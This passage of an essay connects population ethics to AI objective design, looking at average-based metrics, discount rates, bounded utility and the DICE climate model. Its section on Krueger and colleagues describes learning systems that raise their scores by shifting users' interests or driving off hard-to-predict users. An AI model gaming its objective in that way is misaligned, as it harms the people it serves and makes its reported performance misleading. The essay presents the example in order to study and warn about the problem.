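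Sakamoto also notes that the problem can arise with fairly small populations, which weakens the reply that intuition is unreliable about very large numbers. He constructs a rule that avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions by combining a bounded function of total welfare with a second term that is zero if anyone's welfare is zero or less. But under this rule, adding one person at welfare 0 to a very happy population can greatly reduce the population's value.

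Another way out is to let some populations be incomparable. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga note in *Population ethics with thresholds* that most work in population ethics assumes that every pair can be ranked, but a theory can drop this assumption. For example, it could treat adding a life with welfare between two thresholds as making an outcome neither better nor worse, without treating the outcomes with and without that life as equally good. A system that maximizes a single number can't represent such incomparability.

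## Averages taken over the people served

A designer who dislikes the crowded, poor settlements that follow from the total view may use the average instead. Organizations often measure averages already, such as satisfaction per user or deaths per hundred operations. But an average over the people a system currently serves rises whenever someone below the average leaves, so the system can improve its score by changing whom it serves.

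Suppose an app has 1,000 users. On a satisfaction scale from 0 to 10, 900 are at 8 and 100 are at 2. If the 100 leave, the average rises from 7.4 to 8.0, although the other 900 are no happier than before. If the 100 have no better alternative, leaving doesn't help them either.

| Outcome | Average | Sum | Sum if 5 counts as neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 stay as they are | 7.4 | 7,400 | 2,400 |
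| The 100 leave | 8.0 | 7,200 | 2,700 |
| The 100 stay and rise to 5 | 7.7 | 7,700 | 2,700 |
| The 100 stay and rise to 8 | 8.0 | 8,000 | 3,000 |

The average is the same whether the developers lose the unhappy users or solve all their problems. If solving the problems takes any money or effort, losing the users is the better option by this measure. Losing them also gives a higher average than a partial solution that raises their scores to 5.

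The ordinary sum falls when the 100 leave, but a sum that treats 5 as neutral rises. That rise would make sense if a score of 5 meant that using the app was no better than not using it, because the 100 would then gain by leaving. But the midpoint of a survey scale has no such meaning, and treating it as neutral is as arbitrary as using any other unexamined zero point.

### The effect of one more person

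If n people have an average of w̄ and one more person joins at level u, the average changes by

(u − w̄) / (n + 1).

If a person at level u leaves, the average w̄ changes by (w̄ − u) / (n − 1). When the first of the 100 unhappy users leaves, the app's average rises by about 0.005. A fairly satisfied new user, at level 7, lowers it by about 0.0004.

The critical-level view compares each added life with a fixed level, but *Revisiting variable value population principles* points out that a rule's critical level can depend on the population that the new person joins. For the average view, the critical level is the current average, so the better off people already are, the better a new life must be for adding it to count as an improvement.

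A system that could choose its users freely would keep removing those below the average until only the happiest remained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a corresponding problem for populations, in which the average view ranks one person with a slightly better life above any number of people with very good lives. If the only person alive suffers constant torture, with a welfare of −10, adding a million people at −9.9 raises the average.

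### The sadistic conclusion

The average view leads to the sadistic conclusion because the harm that a few miserable lives do to an average is small in a large population, while the effect of good lives below the average grows with their number. Adding k people at level u changes the average by

k × (u − w̄) / (n + k).

When one person at −10 joins the 100 settlers, the average falls by 0.198. Adding five people at 6 would lower it by 0.190, and adding six would lower it by 0.226. On the average view, adding the tormented person is therefore better than adding six people with good lives, so the example needs only six such lives rather than 100. The full definition, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, requires such a case for any number of miserable lives, and we can construct one by starting with a larger population. If a million people live at 10, adding 1,000 people at −10 is better on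 this view than adding 5,100 people at 6.

Some philosophers don't regard this as a serious objection. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Embracing the “sadistic” conclusion* reports a theorem by Arrhenius that, under a few technical assumptions, every theory implies the repugnant conclusion, the sadistic conclusion or an anti-egalitarian conclusion, which ranks an unequal population above an equal one with higher welfare. The post argues that the sadistic conclusion has almost no content. If adding good lives can make an outcome worse, then adding enough of them will be worse than adding some small amount of misery, just as many small losses can outweigh one large one.

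This reply works for someone who already agrees that adding people at 6 makes the settlement worse, but it gives no reason to agree. The average view also ranks adding nobody above either option, so a system would choose the tormented life only if every available plan added someone.

### Hospitals and schools that changed whom they counted

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but such adjustments can use only what is in the records, and surgeons often know more. A surgeon could therefore improve the hospital's published rate by turning away risky patients.

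In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) tested whether this happened. They used Medicare records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994 to compare changes in the two states with changes in the rest of the country. Doctors can choose whom to operate on for bypass surgery because it is usually elective, but hospitals have little control over who arrives with a heart attack because it is an emergency. If bypass patients became healthier and heart-attack patients didn't, the likely reason would be that doctors were selecting healthier patients.

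The paper measured illness by patients' time in hospital and hospital spending in the previous year. It found that bypass patients in the two states became 4% to 5% less ill relative to those elsewhere, while heart-attack patients did not become healthier. In a separate survey that the paper cites, 63% of cardiac surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

The policy looked successful when judged by bypass patients alone, because their death rate within a year fell by about one percentage point. Earlier studies of patients who had surgery had also concluded that care improved dramatically. But among all heart-attack patients, the death rate rose by 0.45 points from a base of about 33%, though the increase was only marginally significant. The clearest harm was to heart-attack patients who had also been in hospital the year before. Their rate of readmission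 with heart failure rose by about two percentage points from a base of 9.4%. Doctors gave these patients fewer angioplasties, an alternative to bypass surgery, and didn't make up for this with more bypasses.

The report cards had benefits too. Sicker patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which may have suited them better. The study covers at most the first four years, and Dranove and colleagues caution that surgeons might improve their skills over a longer period. Their comparison assumes that, without report cards, the two states would have followed the same trends as the others. The harm to sicker patients remained large when they compared the two states with only three nearby ones.

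Schools can raise an average in a similar way. Suppose a school needs a 90% pass rate for a higher rating, and 88 of its 100 pupils would pass. If it exempts three of the pupils who would fail, 88 out of 97 pass, or just under 91%.

Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?* reports that higher-performing Texas schools that sought a favorable rating appear to have responded mainly by exempting low-scoring pupils. Years later, these pupils earned less and were less likely to have completed college. But at schools that risked falling below the minimum standard, pressure to improve seems to have helped. Their pupils were more likely to graduate from a four-year college and earned more at age 25. The effect of a measured average thus depends partly on whether schools can raise it more easily by teaching pupils or by excluding them.

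### Models that lose or change their users

A machine-learning system can lose users even if nobody tries to exclude them. Developers usually train a model to minimize average error, so small groups have little influence on it. If the model serves a group badly, some people in that group leave, and the next version is trained on even less data from the group.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two groups that need different settings, −1 and 1. The model must choose one setting for everyone, and each user's loss is the squared distance between that setting and the one they need. When the groups are equal in size, the best setting is 0, and everyone's loss is 1. But if a few more users from one group happen to leave, the best setting moves towards what the other group needs, so more of the first group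 leave. When the share of users who stay falls exponentially with their loss, any imbalance grows. If only one group remains, the model can use the setting that group needs, and the average loss among its users is zero.

One simulation started with two groups of 1,000 users and added 1,000 new users to each group every round. The model was about equally accurate for both groups at first, but after 500 rounds almost nobody from one group remained.

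They also tested an autocomplete system with 1,000 online workers, who each retyped ten tweets. Half the workers received tweets in African-American English and half in Standard American English. The workers rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using the system, and the researchers used the answers to simulate how the two groups would grow or shrink. The experiment measured stated intentions, not an actual loss of users. The system was far simpler than today's language models, since it predicted each word from only the previous one.

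Some learning methods can make such changes larger because the changes improve the score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a news recommender that developers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its score by getting better at prediction, or by changing its users' interests and driving away those who are hard to predict.

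In their simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers that are zero on average. The best prediction for each is zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict in the next round. An ordinary learner didn't take this shortcut. The researchers then trained several learners at once and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This procedure compares results after several rounds, so it can favor learners that made their own later predictions easier. It often produced learners that took the shortcut, although the formula for scoring predictions hadn't changed.

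In a simulated news service, recommenders trained with this procedure shifted users' interests earlier, faster and further, and changed the mix of users more for the same level of performance. Moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that they couldn't benefit from changes they had made, worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. Because Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that recommendations would affect users, it shows that a training method can increase the effect, but not how large the effect is in real products.

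### Losing people and never creating them

In all these cases, the people who drop out of the average still exist. Patients whom surgeons turn away remain in Medicare's records, which is how Dranove and colleagues could detect the harm. The total and average views agree about a fixed group of patients, so the bypass figures were misleading on either view.

People who were never born are not part of any larger group of existing people, and the total and average views disagree about whether their absence is a loss. The absence of someone below the average still raises the average, whatever the reason they are missing. An objective that maximizes average welfare therefore favors preventing the birth of anyone whose welfare would be below average. The same applies to climate policy if the policy affects how many people are born.

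The evidence about behavior carries over less well. A surgeon who declines to operate on a risky patient would not normally kill that patient, and the learners in these experiments could affect only who used a service or what users liked. The studies show that people and learning systems can respond to an average by changing who is included in it, but not how often a system with power over births or deaths would do so.

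### Fixing the group in advance

The app's developers could keep surveying the original 1,000 users, whether or not they still use the app. If the 100 left and their scores stayed at 2, the average would remain 7.4.

Dranove and colleagues suggest a medical version, in which hospitals report results for everyone with an illness instead of only those who have surgery. California and Wisconsin already published death rates by illness, and the researchers found no robust evidence that this changed who received surgery there. However, these reports used less detailed medical data, so doctors may have given them less attention.

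Averaging over people with an illness works only if those being judged by the average can't affect who falls ill. If a health service prevents the mildest heart attacks, the death rate among the remaining patients rises, even though fewer people die or suffer. The service could avoid this by counting the whole population. But if a system affects births, no one can know in advance who will belong to that population, so fixing the group would mean counting only people alive at one date. Averaging their welfare gives the system a presentist objective, which ignores anyone born later.

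### Counting people who have left

A designer can also keep former users in the average, but must decide what score to give them. If the 100 former users keep their last score of 2, the average stays at 7.4. If they count as 0, it falls to 7.2, and if they count as 5, it rises to 7.7. The developers can ask former users how they are, which is impossible with people who were never born. Scoring those people at 0 leads to the total view, and scoring them at a fixed positive level leads to the critical-level view, as in the settlement's spreadsheet.

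Averaging lifetime welfare over everyone who ever lives is a better repair for deaths than for births, because the average still includes people who have died but leaves out people who were never born. Suppose a 40-year-old settler has welfare of 6 a year and would live another 40 years at that level, while everyone else lives to 80 at 8 a year. If the system averages over the people alive at each moment, her death raises the average. Her death lowers the lifetime average, because her lifetime welfare falls from 480 to 240. But preventing her birth would still raise the lifetime average, since the others have 640 each.

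### Protecting the worst-off

Hashimoto and colleagues propose training the model to limit the loss of the worst-served group that makes up at least a chosen share of users. Their method doesn't require data on who belongs to which group. It gives no weight to users whose loss is below a threshold and extra weight to the largest losses. In their simulation, this kept accuracy at about 80% for the group that ordinary training had driven away.

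In the autocomplete study, the method raised median satisfaction among workers with African-American English tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the system rose from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for the other group. Hashimoto and colleagues link the method to John Rawls's principle of giving priority to the worst-off, and they acknowledge that objections to that principle also apply to the method, including that it is extremely averse to risk. The method can also treat bad data from an attacker as if it came from a badly served minority.

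Other fairness rules can leave the groups in conflict. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) models a system whose fairness rule ties together the decision thresholds for two groups. Raising both thresholds within the range between one group's best setting and the other's keeps more members of one group and drives away more of the other.

The worst-off rule helps retain users because people who are better served are more likely to stay. But if a system can choose its users, a minimum over current users has the same fault as an average. When the 100 unhappy users leave the app, the lowest satisfaction among those who remain rises from 2 to 8. The rule therefore also has to cover people who have left.

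A population axiology that ranks outcomes by their worst life avoids the sadistic conclusion, because it never ranks adding miserable lives above adding good ones. But it gives no weight to the number of people, so one person at welfare 8.1 ranks above ten billion at 8. Adding a child with welfare 7.9 to the ten billion also makes the outcome worse.

A designer could instead rule out any plan that leaves someone below a fixed minimum, then use another objective to choose among the remaining plans. With a minimum of 5, the settlement could not choose plan 4, whose newcomers live at 1. Maximizing the total would then lead to plan 3, with 1,000 people, while maximizing the average would lead to plan 2, with 200.

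## Discount rates and upper limits on utility

An objective that covers many years needs a rule for comparing welfare at different dates, and most reinforcement-learning systems already contain one. Such a system receives a reward rₜ at each step t, and training pushes it to maximize the sum of γᵗ × rₜ over all steps, which is

r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + …

The discount factor, γ, is usually slightly below 1, so a reward counts for less the later it comes.

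Engineers discount for practical reasons. If no reward exceeds 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the discounted sum can't exceed 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so the system can compare plans that never end. Learning also tends to be more stable, because the score depends less on guesses about the remote future. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) cites work that treats discounting as a tool for optimization or regularization (keeping a model from fitting noise in its data).

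These reasons have nothing to do with ethics, but γ becomes an ethical parameter when the rewards are other people's welfare, because it then gives people less weight only for living later. At 1.5% a year, a life 500 years from now counts about 0.0006 as much as the same life today, and at 3% it counts about 0.0000004 as much. Suppose a plan raised each of the 100 settlers from welfare 10 to 10.1 but left a million people in torment at −10 500 years later. At 3%, the gain would be 10 points and the discounted loss about 4, so the plan would count as an improvement.

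The annual discount rate also depends on the length of a time step. With γ at 0.99, welfare a year from now counts for 99% as much as welfare today if a step is a year, but less than 3% as much if a step is a day. An engineer who shortens the steps to get finer control without changing γ greatly reduces the weight the objective gives to later people.

In the four settlement plans, discounting can lead the total view to the same choice as a view that counts only existing people. Suppose all the newcomers are born on the same date, and their welfare is discounted as if it all occurred then. At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, plan 4, with its 99,900 newcomers, is best if they are born within about 356 years. If they are born later, plan 1 is best, because the newcomers' discounted welfare no longer makes up for the settlers' losses. At 3%, the change comes after about 179 years.

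Discounting also affects how fast a system uses resources. If a store of energy can support 2% more lives for each year the system saves it, a system that discounts at 3% uses it at once, while one that discounts at 1.5% keeps saving it. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) lists a wrong discount rate among the mistakes that could make a civilization lose most of its potential value.

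### A person's later years and later people

Someone who prefers a smaller pleasure now to a larger one later accepts a loss to herself, but a planner who discounts the welfare of later generations imposes the loss on other people. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a life that starts 35 years from now counts half as much as an identical life that starts today. In *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) describe this as discriminating by date of birth, and argue that individual impatience, and the market interest rates that partly reflect it, give no moral reason for it.

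A designer who estimates γ from how people save and borrow is therefore measuring the wrong quantity for the objective. The 3% rate in Bostrom's timing model, for example, applied only to existing people's own later years.

But the two kinds of discounting are hard to separate completely. Suppose people discount their own later years at 4% a year, and a planner uses that rate to measure each person's lifetime utility but weights all generations equally. At any given date, the planner then gives an 80-year-old's utility about a tenth of the weight of a 20-year-old's, because it comes 60 years later in life. In an example from Eden (2023), 80-year-olds also get one-tenth of the consumption of 20-year-olds.

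Eden shows that equal consumption across age groups is best only if the planner discounts later generations at the same rate as people discount their own later years. A 20-year-old was born 60 years after an 80-year-old, so the discount for being born later cancels the discount for being older. Discounting by calendar date with a single γ has this effect, but it gives later people less weight. The planner could instead count every year of every life equally, which would favor no age or generation but would override people's preferences about their own lives.

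### Dictatorship of the present

Chichilnisky (1996), in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, precisely defines the "dictatorship of the present" that Eckersley mentions. A rule for ranking futures is such a dictatorship if, whenever it ranks one future above another, there is some date after which no change in the lives of later generations can reverse the ranking. The date can differ between pairs of futures, so the rule need not ignore everything after a fixed year.

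Constant-rate discounting has this property if each year's total welfare is bounded. Suppose it always lies between 0 and 1,000, and the discount rate is 3%. The years from year s onwards can contribute at most about 34,333 × 1.03⁻ˢ to a plan's score, which is less than half a point once s reaches 377. If plan A leads plan B by one point, A stays ahead even if A's welfare falls to 0 and B's rises to 1,000 in every year from year 377 onwards. Chichilnisky and colleagues prove the general result for populations of changing size.

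Their proof requires the discounted number of people to be finite, but a system that controls births could make it infinite. If the population grows by 2% a year forever and the discount rate is 1.5%, each year's people count for more in total than the previous year's, so the sum is infinite. The engineer's guarantee of a finite score also fails, because the reward per step no longer has an upper limit.

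Chichilnisky's remedy adds a long-run term to the discounted sum. In one version, the discounted sum has weight 1 − ω, and the level that people's utility approaches in the long run has weight ω. Changing the lives of any finite number of generations doesn't affect the long-run term, so using that term alone would be a dictatorship of the future. Combining the two avoids a dictatorship of either the present or the future, but the long-run term depends only on how well off people in the far future are, not on how many exist.

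The mixture may also have no best plan. Suppose a dam costs the settlers 10 points whenever they build it and then raises welfare by 0.1 a year forever. At a 3% discount rate, waiting a year saves about 0.3 points and loses 0.1, so it is always better to wait another year, but never building the dam gives up the long-run gain.

### When people discount at different rates

A system that serves several people may have to combine different discount rates. Suppose one settler gives next year a weight of 0.9, another gives it 0.5, and each discounts at a constant rate. Their average weight is 0.7 for next year and 0.53 for the year after. At a constant rate, the second weight would be 0.7², or 0.49, so no single discount factor γ matches the average weights.

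In *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, Feng and Ke (2018) first require a planner with a constant discount rate to prefer one plan to another whenever everyone in the current generation does. If people's discount rates differ, the planner has to copy one person's preferences and ignore everyone else's, except in special cases. This is a problem for a designer who wants to add up existing people's preferences and also use an ordinary discount factor.

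They then require the planner to agree only if all later generations share the preference too. For example, if the current generation would ruin the environment to consume more, the planner may now refuse, because later generations would object.

Giving weight to later generations makes the planner more patient. Suppose each generation is one person who lives for one period, gives the next period half the weight of her own and ignores the past. If the planner gives the parent a weight of 1 and the child a weight of 0.4, the second period counts 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 as much as the first, compared with the 0.5 that each person gives the period after her own.

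If people differ in their tastes as well as their patience, the planner must generally be more patient than the most patient person, provided the time horizon is long enough. In the model, the planner's tastes are a mixture of different families' tastes and must stay the same over time, so each family's influence must shrink at the planner's discount rate. A family's influence on the next period comes from its present members' concern for that period, plus some extra weight for its next generation. Because that extra weight is positive for every family, the planner must discount the future less than any of them does.

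Feng and Ke conclude that a near-zero rate is justifiable, but the theorem only sets an upper limit on the rate. If the most patient person discounts at 2% a year, the planner may discount at 1.9%, and a life 500 years away would still count for less than 0.0001 of a life today. The model also assumes that children inherit their parents' tastes and patience and that every generation has the same number of people, so a planner can't use it to decide how many people there should be.

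Pitis keeps the original list of people or goals and asks what a system needs to combine them consistently. In his example, an agent chooses each day between play, worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work, worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Value of play | Value of work | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | **3.20** |
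| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But the next day, the best plan is again to play for one day and then work, so the agent never starts work and gets the worst result in the table.

Pitis proves that this kind of problem has no general solution if rewards depend only on the current situation and action. The proof assumes the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem, consistency over time, and some influence for every goal. The rewards must therefore also depend on history. His method multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor as time passes. After a day of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9, so starting work immediately scores 2.70 and playing for another day first scores 2.68. The agent therefore starts work as planned. The method only requires the agent to store one extra number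 for each goal.

When applied to people, the method gradually gives more influence to those who are patient. If one group discounts at 1% a year and another at 3%, the first group's relative weight grows about sevenfold in a century.

Another drawback of consistency is that later people must follow a plan based on their ancestors' preferences. Pitis therefore proposes "historical discounting", which lets the influence of past preferences fade. In one example, people slowly come to value occasional play. If old weights keep 90% of their influence at each step, the first decision-maker still gets a score of 3.105 out of a possible 3.2, and the agent eventually plays every tenth day. If the old weights never fade, the agent plays once and then works forever. Pitis calls the choice of discount rate for the combined objective a normative question and leaves it open.

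### The case for discounting

One good reason to give later people less weight is that they may never exist. If the risk of human extinction is 0.1% a year, there is about a 61% chance that anyone will be alive in 500 years, so welfare in that year should count 61% as much in an expected total. Chichilnisky and colleagues call this extinction discounting, and the Stern Review on climate change also favored it. Under this approach, everyone who comes to exist counts equally, and a 3% discount rate would be justified only if the annual risk of extinction were 3%.

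However, a fixed γ poorly represents a risk that the system can change. Suppose a system could halve the annual risk, which would raise the chance of surviving 500 years to about 78%. If the risk appears only as a γ of 0.999, the objective does not reward this reduction. If the system's model of the world also includes the risk of extinction, the objective counts the risk twice.

The economist Kenneth Arrow, drawing on work by Tjalling Koopmans, argued that treating all generations equally would demand too much of people alive now. Suppose the first generation can make an investment that yields a small return every year forever. Without discounting, the returns add up to infinity, so the first generation should keep investing until it has almost nothing left. Discounting for the risk of extinction makes the sum finite but still demands a lot. If that risk is 0.1% a year, giving up one unit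 of welfare is worthwhile for a return of little more than 0.001 units a year.

A common reply is that later people will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them. If consumption per person grows by 2% a year and utility is logarithmic, a dollar's effect on a person's welfare falls by about 2% a year, even if the planner doesn't discount welfare. But this reply doesn't help if the system controls births and maximizes total welfare. The system would then use growth to add people instead of making anyone richer, and earlier people would still have to sacrifice for later ones.

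Arrow also thought that logic required discounting. Koopmans had shown that a ranking of infinitely long futures must favor the present, at least in some cases, if it is continuous and responds to an improvement in any single period. Chichilnisky and colleagues reply that Koopmans was studying an individual consumer. They also prove that expected total utility is well defined without other discounting if the expected number of people before extinction is finite and each person's utility has upper and lower limits.

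A designer worried about sacrifice can directly limit how much a plan takes from people alive now. Discounting goes much further, because it also reduces the weight of harms that present people do to later ones. For example, no one is asking the settlers who leave a million people in torment for a slightly better life to sacrifice anything.

### An upper limit on total welfare

Discounting limits the total score when each year's reward has a limit. A designer can also put a limit on total welfare directly. Let W be total welfare, K the welfare of 10¹⁰ lives, and

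V = W / (W + K).

V approaches 1 as W grows but never reaches it. In the table, everyone has the same positive welfare.

| Number of lives | V |
|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 0.091 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.5 |
| 10¹¹ | 0.909 |
| 10¹² | 0.990 |
| 10²⁰ | almost 1 |

Suppose a system can either secure 10¹¹ lives for certain or take a gamble that leads to 10²⁰ lives if it succeeds and none if it fails. A system that maximizes W takes the gamble if the chance of success is above one in a billion, while one that maximizes V does so only if the chance is above about 91%. Moorhouse and MacAskill use a similar case to explain why some people think value must have an upper limit. Without one, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, can be better than a guaranteed civilization of a hundred billion happy people in our solar system.

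A limit is attractive in an AI objective for the same reason, since a powerful system might otherwise risk everyone's lives on a remote possibility. A limit also makes the goal easier to meet. With 10¹² lives, V is at 99% of its maximum, so a small penalty for taking more resources could outweigh the benefit of expanding further. Without such a penalty, a system that maximizes V will still pursue the remaining 1%.

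The limit doesn't affect the ranking of outcomes that the system can bring about for certain, because V rises whenever W does. Plan 4 is still the best of the four settlement plans, and the repugnant conclusion still follows.

Near the limit, enormous losses of life have little effect on the score. If the population falls by 90%, from 10¹² to 10¹¹, V falls only from 0.990 to 0.909. A larger K makes such losses count for more, but it also makes the system accept riskier gambles. With K equal to the welfare of 10¹² lives, a 9% chance of success would be enough for the system to gamble in the earlier choice.

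### Limits and misery

The formula for V also fails badly if total welfare can be negative. If misery outweighs happiness so much that W is −2K, then V is −2K / −K = 2, which is higher than the score of any world with positive total welfare. A programmer who tested the formula only on positive totals wouldn't notice the error. Replacing W + K with |W| + K fixes it and gives V a lower limit of −1.

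But a lower limit makes the system take reckless gambles when things are already very bad. At W = −10K, the score is about −0.91. A coin flip between bringing W up to 0 and adding unlimited further misery has an expected score of about −0.5, so the system takes it. Moorhouse and MacAskill regard this as a strong reason to reject any meaningful lower limit. Without one, though, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a very good one. If the best possible future scores 1, extinction 0 and the worst possible future −10,000, then extinction scores higher than a gamble with a 99.9% chance of the best future and a 0.1% chance of the worst.

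The limit's effect also depends on whether it applies before or after misery is subtracted from happiness. Suppose it applies after, and there are 10²⁰ happy lives and 10²⁰ equally miserable ones, so W is zero. Adding 10¹¹ happy lives raises the score from 0 to 0.909, although the proportion of misery hardly changes. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible that such a tiny change could matter so much.

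A designer could instead apply the limit to happiness and misery separately and then subtract one from the other. The objective is then extremely sensitive to rare misery. If one life in a billion is miserable, a future of 10²⁰ lives contains 10¹¹ miserable ones and scores about 1 − 0.909 = 0.091. A future with only a billion happy lives and no misery gets the same score.

### A limit on each person's utility

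Limiting each person's utility doesn't limit the total across people. If no life can score more than 1, then 10²⁰ lives at 0.5 score a billion times as much as 10¹¹ lives at 0.5, and the system still accepts the one-in-a-billion gamble. Chichilnisky and colleagues combine a limit on each person's utility with a total over everyone who ever lives, so their objective keeps the total view's incentive to add people.

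An upper limit on utility can even lead to more crowding. In the settlement with $5 million a year and a zero level of $340, logarithmic utility, which has no upper limit, led to about 5,410 people. With the formula 1 − c₀/c, which never exceeds 1, the system would create about 7,350 people on $680 each.

Scaling each settler's utility from 0 to 1 did stop Tara from dominating the sum, but only because the list of people was fixed.

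### People who are far away or long dead

A limit on total welfare makes a system's willingness to gamble depend on people it can't affect. If W includes everyone who ever lives anywhere, it includes people who died long ago and perhaps beings in distant galaxies. The table shows how likely 10²⁰ additional lives must be before the system gives up a certain 10¹¹ for a chance at them, assuming K is again the welfare of 10¹⁰ lives and everyone is equally well off.

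| Other lives, whatever the system does | Lowest acceptable chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| 10¹¹ | 48% |
| 10¹² | 9% |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.01% |
| 10²⁵ | one in a billion |

The system would therefore be more willing to risk everyone alive today if it learned that ancient populations were larger than historians thought, or if it also counted animals. Tarsney and Thomas note that Earth has hosted billions of mammals and trillions of vertebrates at any time in its recent history.

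With enough other lives, the limit has almost no effect, because the system can change W only by a tiny fraction and the curve of V is nearly straight over such a small range. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this is probably the case, because the universe is so large that it very likely contains many other civilizations. A limit on the value of the whole universe would then provide little protection against extreme gambles.

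A designer could apply the limit only to the difference the system makes, leaving out everyone else's welfare. This restores the protection, but the system may then choose an option that is worse overall. Suppose distant beings have a total welfare of either 0 or 10, with equal probability. One option adds 5 in either case, so the overall total is 5 or 15. Another adds 16 if their welfare is 0 and subtracts 4 if it is 10, so the overall total is 16 or 6. The second option is better overall, since its two equally likely totals are each 1 higher, but the system may choose the first because the limit reduces the value it assigns to adding 16.

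The second option is better overall because it gives even chances of a total of 16 or 6, while the first gives even chances of 15 or 5. But if the system scores the difference d as d / (|d| + 10), the first option scores 0.33 and the second has an expected score of about 0.16, so the system chooses the first.

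## Population ethics inside climate-economy models

Since about 1990, economists have used integrated assessment models, which join a simplified economy to a simplified climate, to work out how fast the world should cut greenhouse-gas emissions. They optimize a formula with a discount rate, a zero point and a sum over people. The best-known model is the Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy model, or DICE, created by William Nordhaus. Its code is public, so anyone can check what population ethics the objective contains, and researchers have measured how much these ethical assumptions affect climate policy.

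### The objective of DICE

In DICE, cutting emissions costs money soon, while the damage that the cuts prevent would come later. The model looks for the policy that maximizes

W = sum of L(t) × u(c(t)) × (1 + ρ)^(−t) over all periods t,

where L is the world's population, c is consumption per person, u turns consumption into utility and ρ is the rate of pure time preference. Utility per person times the number of people is total utility, so this is the total view with a discount. If the population grows from 8 billion to 10 billion, the same gain for each person counts 25% more in the later period, before discounting. Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy*, noted that all leading models that optimize climate policy shared this objective.

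The formula came from growth theory, where it is standard. In *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) write that one can read the optimization either as a way to compare policies or merely as a simulation of competitive markets. They say their approach does not argue that the results are socially desirable. But a government that adopts the model's optimal carbon price as a target relies on the objective that produced it, whatever the modelers intended.

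Multiplying by population seemed uncontroversial because population was an input. In the 2023 version of DICE, population follows United Nations projections and approaches 10.8 billion whatever the climate policy. *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon* (2026) likewise takes population from an outside scenario, in a model that is otherwise close to DICE. Policies in such models can make people richer or poorer but can't change how many people there are.

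### The zero in the published code

GAMS's *nordhausdice.py*, a copy of the 2016 version of DICE on the website of an optimization-software company, calculates each person's utility as

u = (c^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η) − 1,

where c is in thousands of dollars a year. The parameter η is 1.45 and determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Utility is zero when c^(−0.45) = 0.55, which gives a consumption of about $3,775 a year. The supplement to Scovronick and colleagues' paper gives the same figure as DICE's implied critical level.

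That is about $10 a day, and billions of people live on less. Taken literally as population ethics, the formula would assign their lives negative value. This doesn't appear in the results because DICE calculates utility from the world's average consumption, which is above the zero level in every period.

Each "− 1" in the formula moves the zero:

| Consumption per person | Neither constant | First constant only | Both constants |
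|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −2.22 | 0 | −1.00 |
| $3,775 | −1.22 | 1.00 | 0 |
| $10,000 | −0.79 | 1.43 | 0.43 |
| $100,000 | −0.28 | 1.94 | 0.94 |

Without the constants, the formula divides a positive number by −0.45, so utility is negative at every income. Barrage and Nordhaus print the 2023 formula in this form, with η at 1.5, which makes each person's utility −2/√c. As long as population is an input, omitting the constants doesn't change the optimal carbon price, emissions or temperature.

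If the population were also optimized, the constants would determine the result. Suppose the settlement again has $5 million a year, shared equally among any number of people. With both constants, total utility is highest with about 580 people on $8,620 each. With only the first constant, it is highest with about 2,190 people on $2,280 each. With neither, every additional person lowers total utility, however rich everyone is, so the total is highest with no people.

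A programmer could easily overlook this. The GAMS file also adds a constant of about −10,994 to the final sum, and a comment describes this and another scaling factor as unnecessary for the calculations. That is true of a constant added only once. The constants inside the utility formula look just as dispensable, but they are added for every person, so their total depends on population size.

### Population growth and the carbon price

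Scovronick and colleagues tested how the objective's treatment of population affects climate policy. They ran the 2013 version of DICE with the UN's high, medium and low population projections, which differ by half a child per woman, and with an "Ultralow" scenario in which fertility settles at 1.5. Apart from the population paths and the objective, they changed only the savings rate, which they fixed at 25.8%.

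For each path, they calculated the optimal carbon price under DICE's own objective and under an alternative without the factor L(t). The alternative adds up each period's average utility, with the same discounting. Under DICE's objective, the optimal price in 2025 was 85% higher with the high projection than with the low one, and in 2050 it was 120% higher. Under the alternative, the 2025 gap was only 5%.

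A larger future population affects the price by producing more emissions, which matters under both objectives, and by giving later periods more weight under DICE's objective. To separate these effects, the researchers used one population path to calculate emissions and another to weight each period's utility. The price depended mainly on the weighting path in the early decades, and the emissions path became more important late in the 21st century.

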